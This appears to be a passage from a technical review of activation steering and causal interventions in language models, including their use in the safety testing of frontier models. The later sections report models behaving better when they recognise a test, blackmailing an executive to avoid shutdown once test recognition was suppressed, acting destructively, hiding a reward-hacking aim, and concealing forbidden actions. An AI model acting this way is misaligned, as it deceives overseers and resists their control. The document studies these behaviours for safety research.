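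Take one prompt with steering and another without. With $\tilde{r}$ for the steered activation, $r'$ for the unsteered one and $\Theta$ for the weights, the squared gap between them is

$$g(\Theta) = \lVert r'(\Theta) - \tilde{r}(\Theta) \rVert^2$$

A mean-difference vector is an average of the model's activations, so $g$ is an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a polynomial has only a few roots. Mishra and colleagues construct one setting of the weights for which $g$ isn't zero, so the probability that it is zero for randomly drawn weights is zero. Earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues shows that ordinary training preserves this kind of result. Because the pairs of prompts are countable, the probability that $g$ is zero for any of them is also zero.

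Someone could deliberately choose a steering vector that makes the activation at one position match another prompt's. A further theorem shows that the two runs' activations would almost surely differ at the next token.

Zhu and Zhu prove that steering can imitate an extra prompt token. This is compatible with the result from Mishra and colleagues, who deny the reverse, that a prompt can reproduce the state that steering creates. Their theorem doesn't rule out a prompt that produces the same text as steering, because different states can lead to the same words.

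The proof also doesn't establish how far a steered state is from a natural one, and the two could in principle be extremely close. Mishra and colleagues measured this distance in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, using ten prompts for each of two steering vectors. At each position they tried every token in the vocabulary and compared the resulting activation with the recorded one. For unsteered activations, the right token matched almost exactly, and the search recovered the whole prompt. For steered activations, the search failed at the first token every time, because even the closest match was far away. The closest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, so steering had moved the activation away from its own prompt without bringing it near another. The search covered only prompts of the same length. The proof also ignores the rounding that real computers do,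 although the result held in a test on a model with heavily rounded weights.

Hewitt asks for a definition of naturalness. The theorem also rules out defining a natural steering vector as one that produces states some prompt can reach, because mean-difference vectors would fail that test along with the optimised ones. A useful definition would have to measure how close a state is to ordinary activations.

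### Is leaving those states harmful?

Unreachability alone can't explain why strong steering ruins the text. The proof applies at every nonzero strength, even one too small to change a word, whereas Bas and Novak found that coherence declined over a range of strengths. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ordinary activations sit in stable regions with sharp boundaries, and that small changes within a region have little effect. If so, a weakly steered activation would be unreachable but harmless until stronger steering pushed it across a boundary.

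Part of the damage probably comes from shrinking everything else in the stream. If an activation has length 10 and a researcher adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it, the sum has length 14.1. After the usual rescaling, the original contents, including information about the topic, the grammar and the user's question, are 71% as large as before. If the added vector has length 30, they are 32% as large.

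Some researchers blame the extra length itself and prefer to rotate the activation towards the concept without lengthening it. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* finds that steering methods differ mainly in how they combine turning the activation with changing its length. The related post *a geometric account of activation steering through angle* argues that earlier work on rotation hadn't properly tested whether keeping the length fixed is necessary. There is some reason to doubt that it is, because each block rescales its input, so the next block receives the same vector from an addition as from a rotation through the same angle. Length matters afterwards, because the contributions that later layers add turn a longer stream less, which makes it harder for those layers to correct. A contribution of length 5 at right angles turns a stream of length 10 by 27 degrees, but a stream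 of length 14.1 by only 19.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though. Near the midpoint of Wurgaft and colleagues' straight paths, unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any sensible answer. An activation at the midpoint is never longer than the longer of the two at the ends, so these activations were unusual because of their location, not their length. A strong steering vector can both lengthen an activation and move it into such a region, and we can't tell from a drop in fluency alone which change caused it.

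## What a successful intervention shows about the model

Researchers often treat successful steering as evidence of how a model represents a concept. If adding a direction $v$ makes a model's replies more honest, as predicted, the usual argument is that only a direction the model uses for honesty would have this effect, so the model must represent honesty along $v$. As Ronge and colleagues note, Anthropic's team steered Claude 3 Sonnet partly "to verify our feature interpretations". Ronge and colleagues adopt a stricter definition from Freiesleben. Under this definition, part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept appears in the input and if changing it changes the concept's role in the prediction, but steering tests only the second condition.

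A successful intervention does not prove that the model uses the direction being steered. Researchers may have misdescribed the behaviour, for example if a vector meant to reduce sycophancy actually encourages disagreement. But the weaker step in the argument is the assumption that only a direction the model uses could produce the effect.

### A patch that activates a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a direction can change a model's answer as predicted even if the model doesn't use that direction on ordinary inputs. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first records which of two names comes first in a sentence, but no later component uses it. The second determines the score of an answer, but is 0 on every ordinary input.

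One prompt gives the activation $(0, 0)$ and another gives $(2, 0)$. Replacing the whole of the first activation with the second changes nothing, because the score is 0 either way. Now patch only along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two readings along $v$ are 0 and $\sqrt{2}$, so the patched activation is

$$(0, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$$

and the score rises to 1. Patching along either coordinate alone would do nothing. The diagonal works because it differs between the prompts through the first coordinate, which Makelov and colleagues call causally disconnected, and affects the answer through the second, which they call dormant.

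MLP blocks have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each block's 3,072 neurons feed into a 768-dimensional residual stream, so their activations can vary in at least 2,304 dimensions without changing the block's output.

Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on the name task from the work on backup heads, in which a sentence mentions Mary once and John twice and should end with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that encodes the order of the names. DAS trained the direction by gradient descent so that patching along it from another prompt made the model answer as if the names were in that prompt's order. They searched in an MLP block that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, and how often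 the answer flipped. If a patch removed more than 100% of the preference, the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | MLP: preference removed | MLP: answers flipped | Stream: preference removed | Stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
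| Whole activation | −8% | 0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that has no effect by itself, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect. (Nothing in the stream is disconnected from every later component, so for that column they removed the part that the name mover heads ignore when choosing where to attend.)

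They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP weights with random numbers, so such a direction doesn't have to reflect anything the block has learned. They suggest that dormant pathways also explain why edits to a fact succeed in layers that don't seem to store it.

### Is it an illusion?

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by the developers of DAS, objects that removing the disconnected part can make a genuine direction fail the test too. Its example is a toy network from Makelov et al., in which an input $x$ produces the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is twice the second value plus the third. The third value carries the signal, but without its disconnected part, the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ becomes $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the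 full direction changes the output from 1 to 5, while patching along the shortened one changes it only to 1.8.

This result depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1. After rescaling, the patch does bring the output to 5, but the equivalent patch for the illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ does too, so the test still doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network.

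Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2% of flipped answers as a failure to find any structure in the MLP block. The model's preference for a name can halve without changing its answer, for instance when the name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three components with an effect this large would together flip the answer.

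According to the reply, the remaining effects are facts about the geometry of activations and will be common. The reply exposes a weakness in one test, but it doesn't account for the comparison with the whole activation, where copying everything the block computes for the other name order does not weaken the right answer. The block could still contain two relevant signals that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely because almost every MLP block between two communicating components would need such a pair.

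### When part of an activation does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use the effect of the whole activation as a general reference. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the activations on two prompts, and let $w$ record how strongly the answer responds to each coordinate. For small changes, patching along a unit direction $d$ and patching the whole activation have the effects

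$$e(d) \approx (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta), \qquad e_{\text{whole}} \approx w \cdot \Delta$$

If we split the activation into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to the effect of the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the others is in the opposite direction. The direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$ has the largest effect. In the example above, $\Delta = (2, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$, so the whole activation has no effect and the halfway direction has an effect of 1. With $w = (1, 1)$, the whole activation has an effect of 2 and the halfway direction about 2.4.

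DAS usually trains a direction to make the desired answer as probable as possible, which favors directions with a larger effect than replacing the entire input. Across 14 models, patching a DAS direction just before the output exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. The median effect was 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, it typically came within about 3%. The excess therefore comes largely from the training objective.

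The gap can be much wider earlier in the network. In a film review, replacing the whole activation at the verb produced 9% of the total effect of changing the review's sentiment, while the learned direction produced 86%. Directions found without training can also have a larger effect than the whole activation. Over most of the tasks, directions halfway between mean differences and gradient directions had 2.11 times its effect, while mean differences alone had 0.88 times and gradient directions alone 0.93 times.

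A direction that has a larger effect than the whole activation isn't necessarily illusory, though, since this is also true of the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. A direction can also be illusory without having a larger effect. The illusory direction in their toy network has exactly the same effect as the whole activation.

### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

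Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoders and DAS all move activations away from those the model normally produces. They call this harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs don't activate. Whether it does harm also depends on the claim being made, because a change that doesn't affect the output can still mislead someone who is studying an intermediate layer.

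Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers can detect the pernicious cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, they planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit fires only when a reading exceeds the highest value it reaches on any test prompt, so the units don't change the models' answers to those prompts. Switching the units off shows which successful interventions depended on them.

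How far an intervention moved the activation was a poor guide to whether it succeeded by using a planted pathway. When the task was to choose "he" or "she", distance from the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying such successes, where 0.5 is chance. They tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successes were.

A better test restricts every later neuron to its range on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. The score was at least 0.82 when a pathway drove individual neurons outside their normal range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

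DAS tended to find the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when these pathways were detectable in single neurons, they were the main cause of 81–100% of DAS's successful interventions. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen kept DAS from using its usual direction. Hidden pathways may therefore be rare in practice, although checking for neurons outside their normal range would miss pathways that keep every neuron within it.

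### Many vectors, one behaviour

Several different vectors may act through the model's usual pathway and have the same effect. On a single prompt, adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of a vector $v$ changes a behaviour score by about $\alpha\,(g \cdot v)$, where $g$ gives the score's sensitivity to each coordinate. If $g = (1, 0, 0)$, then the vectors $(1, 0, 0)$, $(1, 2, 0)$ and $(1, -3, 5)$ all change the score by about the same amount. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, measuring one score leaves 4,095 dimensions of the vector undetermined, and each further independent measurement reduces that number by one.

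Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a stronger claim. They argue that one can add certain vectors to $v$ without changing any output, at least for small edits. If the matrix $J$ records how all the logits respond to the activation and $J v_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and no test of the model's outputs can tell $v$ from $v + v_0$.

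In one study, researchers built steering vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in two models. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 changed the trait scores by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. They also compared the mean-difference vector with the direction along which activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, but their scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This comparison doesn't show how far either vector moved the score from its unsteered value, so both may have had little effect.

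The logits do not support the stronger claim. In Qwen2.5-3B, adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed the logits by 85–105% as much as the steering itself had. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that this change was about 0.7 times as large as the change from switching to a random vector. But geometry alone would suggest that ratio. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are about 1.41 apart, while $v$ and $v$ plus a perpendicular vector of length 1 are 1 apart, which gives a ratio of 0.71.

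Their estimate that 86–94% of directions are inert is also doubtful, because it measures how much activations vary, not how the output responds. Activations hardly vary along a dormant direction, but intervening on that direction can still change the answer.

Successful steering suggests that $v$ overlaps with something later layers respond to, but many other vectors may overlap with it too. A score for formality or honesty can't identify a unique vector, and Hewitt's trained vectors show that a vector can steer well without representing any one concept.

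### Concepts one can read but not use

Conversely, a probe (a classifier trained to read a concept from a model's activations) can succeed even if the model doesn't use that concept. In the two-dimensional example, a probe could recover the order of the names perfectly from the first coordinate, but changing that coordinate would have no effect.

This also happens in real models. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a 2026 study by Konrad and colleagues in which a probe could read the moral framing of a text from a model's activations. The framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts, because the direction that encoded it was almost perpendicular to the direction that determined the verdicts. Wu and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and others, which found that the activation of a neuron in GPT-2 XL can correlate strongly with a concept but have little or no effect on tasks that involve it.

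Finding a direction that detects a problem doesn't guarantee that changing that direction will correct it. In AxBench, choosing sparse autoencoder features that were much better at detecting concepts did not improve steering.

A failed intervention doesn't prove that the model ignores the concept. Other components may compensate for the edit, or the model may use the concept along another direction. For example, suppose two coordinates both encode honesty, but the model uses only the second. If a probe relies on the first, editing along the probe's direction will fail.

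### Controls that strengthen the inference

Comparing a vector with random vectors of equal length can rule out that any disturbance would have the same effect. But as the audit of the sycophancy vector showed, it can't rule out that other vectors partly overlapping with the tested one would have that effect too. It also helps to include a case that should pass. Luo and colleagues applied their audit to vectors for continuing English text in French, which passed every comparison in two models. Neither result held in a check that allowed slightly uneven odds in the random labelling.

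Testing on new prompts guards against overfitting but not against illusions. Makelov and colleagues' illusory direction also worked on sentences with new names, objects and templates. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's groups of tasks, there were 224 cases where a single direction could have a larger effect than the whole, and in 223 of them it still did on test prompts. A more demanding test is to predict a different consequence from the one used to choose the direction, and check whether it occurs. The concept swaps in arithmetic allowed such a test, because replacing each intermediate number should produce its own final answer.

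The most direct check on a learned direction is to copy a whole activation from another real prompt, which requires no training and only a few runs. If the copied activation has no effect but the learned direction does, the direction's success is not evidence that the model uses that location. Tanyel and Ayvaz also recommend fixing the attention weights at their original values, which removed 58% of the excess inside the network but only 10% of the whole activation's effect. Copying a whole activation can't isolate a concept, though, because it transfers everything else that differs between the prompts.

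Agreement between methods is most convincing when they use different evidence. Makelov and colleagues trained a residual stream direction on the model's answers, then compared it with the direction that most shifted the name mover heads' attention from one name to the other. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

Agreement in scores alone can mislead. Arora and colleagues found that methods for ranking a model's components disagreed mainly about MLP blocks. Even a random order scores about 0.25 on a standard benchmark for these rankings, because the score is computed by adding components until the whole model is restored.

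## Interventions in the safety testing of frontier models

Before releasing a model, a developer places it in situations where it could misbehave and counts how often it does. The count is misleading if the model recognises the situation as a test and behaves better for that reason. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". In their own safety testing, developers now use steering mainly to suppress it and find out what the model would do if it believed the situation was real.

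The best-known case is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released in September 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses it as the motivating example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

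*Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that evaluation awareness increased during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and that SAE features related to evaluations became more active. The researchers steered Sonnet 4.5 along these features and along contrastive vectors, built from pairs such as a statement that the scenario is fictional and a statement that it is real. The model then mentioned being tested less often, but its misaligned responses increased only in some cases.

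The problem has persisted in later models. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 essay, quotes the outside evaluator Apollo Research as unable to rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained Claude Opus 4.6's low rate of deception. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, the report published with the model, mentions "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness", although the model improved on most alignment measures. Anthropic again suppressed the relevant directions in Claude Mythos Preview. Misaligned behaviour increased, especially cooperation with people trying to misuse the model, according to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*.

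### Blackmail with and without signs of a test

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes one such experiment. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovered an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the Jacobian lens (J-lens) showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

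Gurnee and colleagues collected 28 tokens that suggested an artificial situation, such as "fictional", "benchmark", "simulation" and "mock". They removed the corresponding directions at every position in the middle layers and ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times.

| | Unaltered model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

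The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the runs are independent, 0 out of 180 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%, and 13 out of 180 with a rate between about 4% and 12%. The researchers conclude that recognising the test was one cause of the good behaviour. Other causes also contributed, since the altered model still refused in 167 runs, mostly on ethical grounds.

Removing the directions may have changed something else as well, which would weaken this inference. The words "fake" and "sham" don't apply only to tests. In another transcript, "fake" appeared in the J-lens when Opus 4.6 decided to plant an invented bug in some code and present it as a discovery. It also appeared when Opus 4.5 recognised that someone had fabricated its search results to manipulate it. Removing these directions could therefore weaken the model's representation of dishonesty in general.

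A second difficulty is that the loss of test recognition may not fully explain the ablation's effect. The unaltered model did not mention a test in 29% of runs, or about 52, and it attempted blackmail in none of them. If it had failed to recognise the test in those runs, and if it attempts blackmail 7% of the time without such recognition, about four of them should have included blackmail, and the probability of seeing none would be only about 2%. Perhaps the model recognised the test silently in many of these runs, or perhaps they came mostly from versions of the scenario that seldom lead to blackmail. Otherwise, the ablation must have encouraged blackmail in some other way too.

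The model's written reasoning supports the researchers' interpretation. After the ablation, the model still reasoned coherently, but it treated the shutdown as a real threat instead of first remarking that this was a test. General damage to the model would be unlikely to cause such a specific change.

### Controls for side effects

Comparing blackmail rates in altered and unaltered runs can't show whether a change comes from the model no longer recognizing the test or from a side effect of the intervention. Ablating unrelated directions is a useful control if it disturbs the model equally. In a separate experiment on how the model describes experience, Gurnee and colleagues matched each control to the size of the real ablation at the same layer and token. Some controls used SAE features, and others used the model's activations on unrelated text, in one version with their main J-lens components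 removed. The real ablation reduced the language of experience more than the controls did. In the blackmail scenario, if equally large unrelated ablations left the rate near zero, that would rule out a general disturbance as the explanation, but not a side effect specific to ablating words like "fake".

A more informative control would apply the same ablation in scenarios the model already treats as real. If the ablation works only by removing the model's recognition that it is being tested, it should change behaviour little in those scenarios. If misbehaviour still rises, part of the effect has another cause.

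Researchers also need to check that steering changes recognition at all, because a model can stop mentioning a test and still represent it. Gurnee and colleagues computed a score from the J-lens probabilities $p$ of two telling words and 100 unrelated control words:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log p(\text{fictional}) + \log p(\text{simulation})\big] - \tfrac{1}{100}\sum_{c} \log p(c)$$

The researchers averaged the score over the middle layers. In Opus 4.6, adding a contrastive vector raised the score and subtracting it lowered the score, as expected, on all six sets of evaluations they tried. This confirms that the vector affects the intended concept, but not that it leaves other concepts unchanged. The score is also crude. Only ten of 16 evaluations scored above ordinary conversations with Claude, and "fictional" could appear because a user is discussing a novel.

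Rewriting the test is an alternative to intervening on the model's activations. When researchers removed artificial details from prompts but kept the task, the score fell on all 11 sets of evaluations, and the fall was statistically significant on eight. Such edits reduce recognition of the test without eliminating it. They can also have side effects, such as making misbehaviour more tempting, but these should differ from the side effects of steering. If both methods revealed the same misbehaviour, reduced recognition would be a more likely cause than side effects.

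### Emotion representations

Developers also alter internal states other than the model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) found representations of emotions in Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they influence what the model writes. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vector represents an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character or the assistant, so it doesn't necessarily represent the model's own state. Steering with such a vector could therefore also change how the model interprets the people in a test scenario.

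Anthropic used emotion vectors to investigate why Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless actions during tasks. According to *Section 4b*, an online digest of the model's system card, steering towards peaceful or relaxed states made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or a cautious, analytical or perfectionist persona had the opposite effect.

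These results are somewhat easier to interpret than those of the blackmail experiment. A general disturbance would be unlikely to make destructive actions more common with one group of vectors and less common with another. The researchers also found the same pattern just before destructive actions in runs without steering, with positive emotions unusually strong and negative emotions and rigour unusually weak. That makes it less likely that steering created a mechanism the model never otherwise uses. Both signs could still have a common cause, such as the model representing the task as nearly finished.

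### Reading first and intervening afterwards

In most of Anthropic's published audits with the J-lens, researchers only read the activations. In one audit, they examined a model that others had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its replies while hiding this aim. At the start of its responses, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 J-lens words even on unrelated prompts, such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared in a model without the hidden aim. This result makes the J-lens a promising screening tool, but it doesn't show that those representations cause the behaviour.

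In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that expressed ethical principles. Its behaviour then improved on uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Removing the representations of those words reversed most of the improvement. This intervention is better evidence that the representations contributed to the improvement, though the same doubt about side effects applies.

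In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in full sentences, which can express more than a list of words, and another copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. During the audit of Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented the situation as a test although its output didn't mention this. But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. The essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the describing model can hallucinate thoughts, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to a given explanation.

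In one comparison, an AI investigator assessed 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts, using either the J-lens or text descriptions. It did about as well with the J-lens as with the descriptions on four transcripts, and worse on two. On a transcript about reward hacking, it scored 4.5 out of 10 with the J-lens and 10 with the descriptions. The correct answers came from the study that introduced the descriptions, so the comparison favours them and can't be used to measure how often they are wrong.

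### Will steering stop working?

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that developers shouldn't rely on single steering vectors for much longer. Steering has to be strong enough that the model doesn't recover from it, but weak enough that the text stays coherent. The essay predicts that this range of useful strengths will shrink as models get better at noticing errors in their own text. It cites the restarts in Llama 3.3 70B as evidence of recovery, although successful restarts were rare.

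For the essay, Claude ran an experiment that tried to make Google's Gemma 3 models answer falsely that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The steering vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk" in otherwise identical sentences. At each steering strength, Claude measured how many replies contained "owl" and how much performance fell on five simple Python problems. A range of strengths made the smaller models give the false answer without ruining their code, but the larger models became incoherent before they gave it. Claude tested two further questions on only the three smaller models and found the same trend with size.

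Commenters objected that the experiment used the simplest form of steering, and that better vectors or edits to more layers might still work in large models. One commenter reported that a method that steers through the weights showed no clear limit in models of up to 12 billion parameters. The author accepted that the experiment was only a warning sign, but replied that safety testing is in a bad position if it depends on someone always finding a better method in time.

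The Gemma experiment also differs from the interventions used in safety testing. Larger models may store a fact like the caracara's family more redundantly, as the author suggests, which would make it harder to override. A model's inference that it is being tested is less certain, and may be easier to suppress. The blackmail experiment removed directions, whereas the Gemma experiment added one. Anthropic's interventions also changed the behaviour of Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, which are far more capable than any Gemma 3 model. The essay's forecast therefore has little direct support so far. A more specific danger is that a model might detect the altered activations during a test, as models sometimes can, and take them as a sign that it is being tested.

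### What the laboratories want from interpretability

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. Under its new "pragmatic" approach, it judges methods by measurable tasks that stand in for a real safety problem. The change followed disappointing work on SAEs in 2024, when the team had measured progress by how well SAEs reconstructed activations, which it later found was a poor guide to their usefulness. The team recommends trying simple methods first, including prompting, steering and reading a model's written reasoning. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites the audit of Sonnet 4.5 as a case where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

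On this view, researchers should treat intervening and reading as tools and use whichever performs better on the task. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that success at intervention tends to replace understanding as the goal. For example, if steering against evaluation awareness is judged by how much misbehaviour it uncovers, a vector that simply makes the model behave worse will score well.

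On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from trying to fully explain neural networks towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, so inspecting only its text may miss more. The team therefore wants to monitor activations directly, both in training and after release. Another reason is the need to find out why AI systems, including Claude, have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

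Anthropic's plan relies more on reading the model's internal representations than DeepMind's example does, because a monitor has to detect misbehaviour while the model is acting. Intervention is more useful in later investigations, when researchers can rerun a recorded incident without the representation they suspect of causing the misbehaviour and see whether the model still misbehaves.
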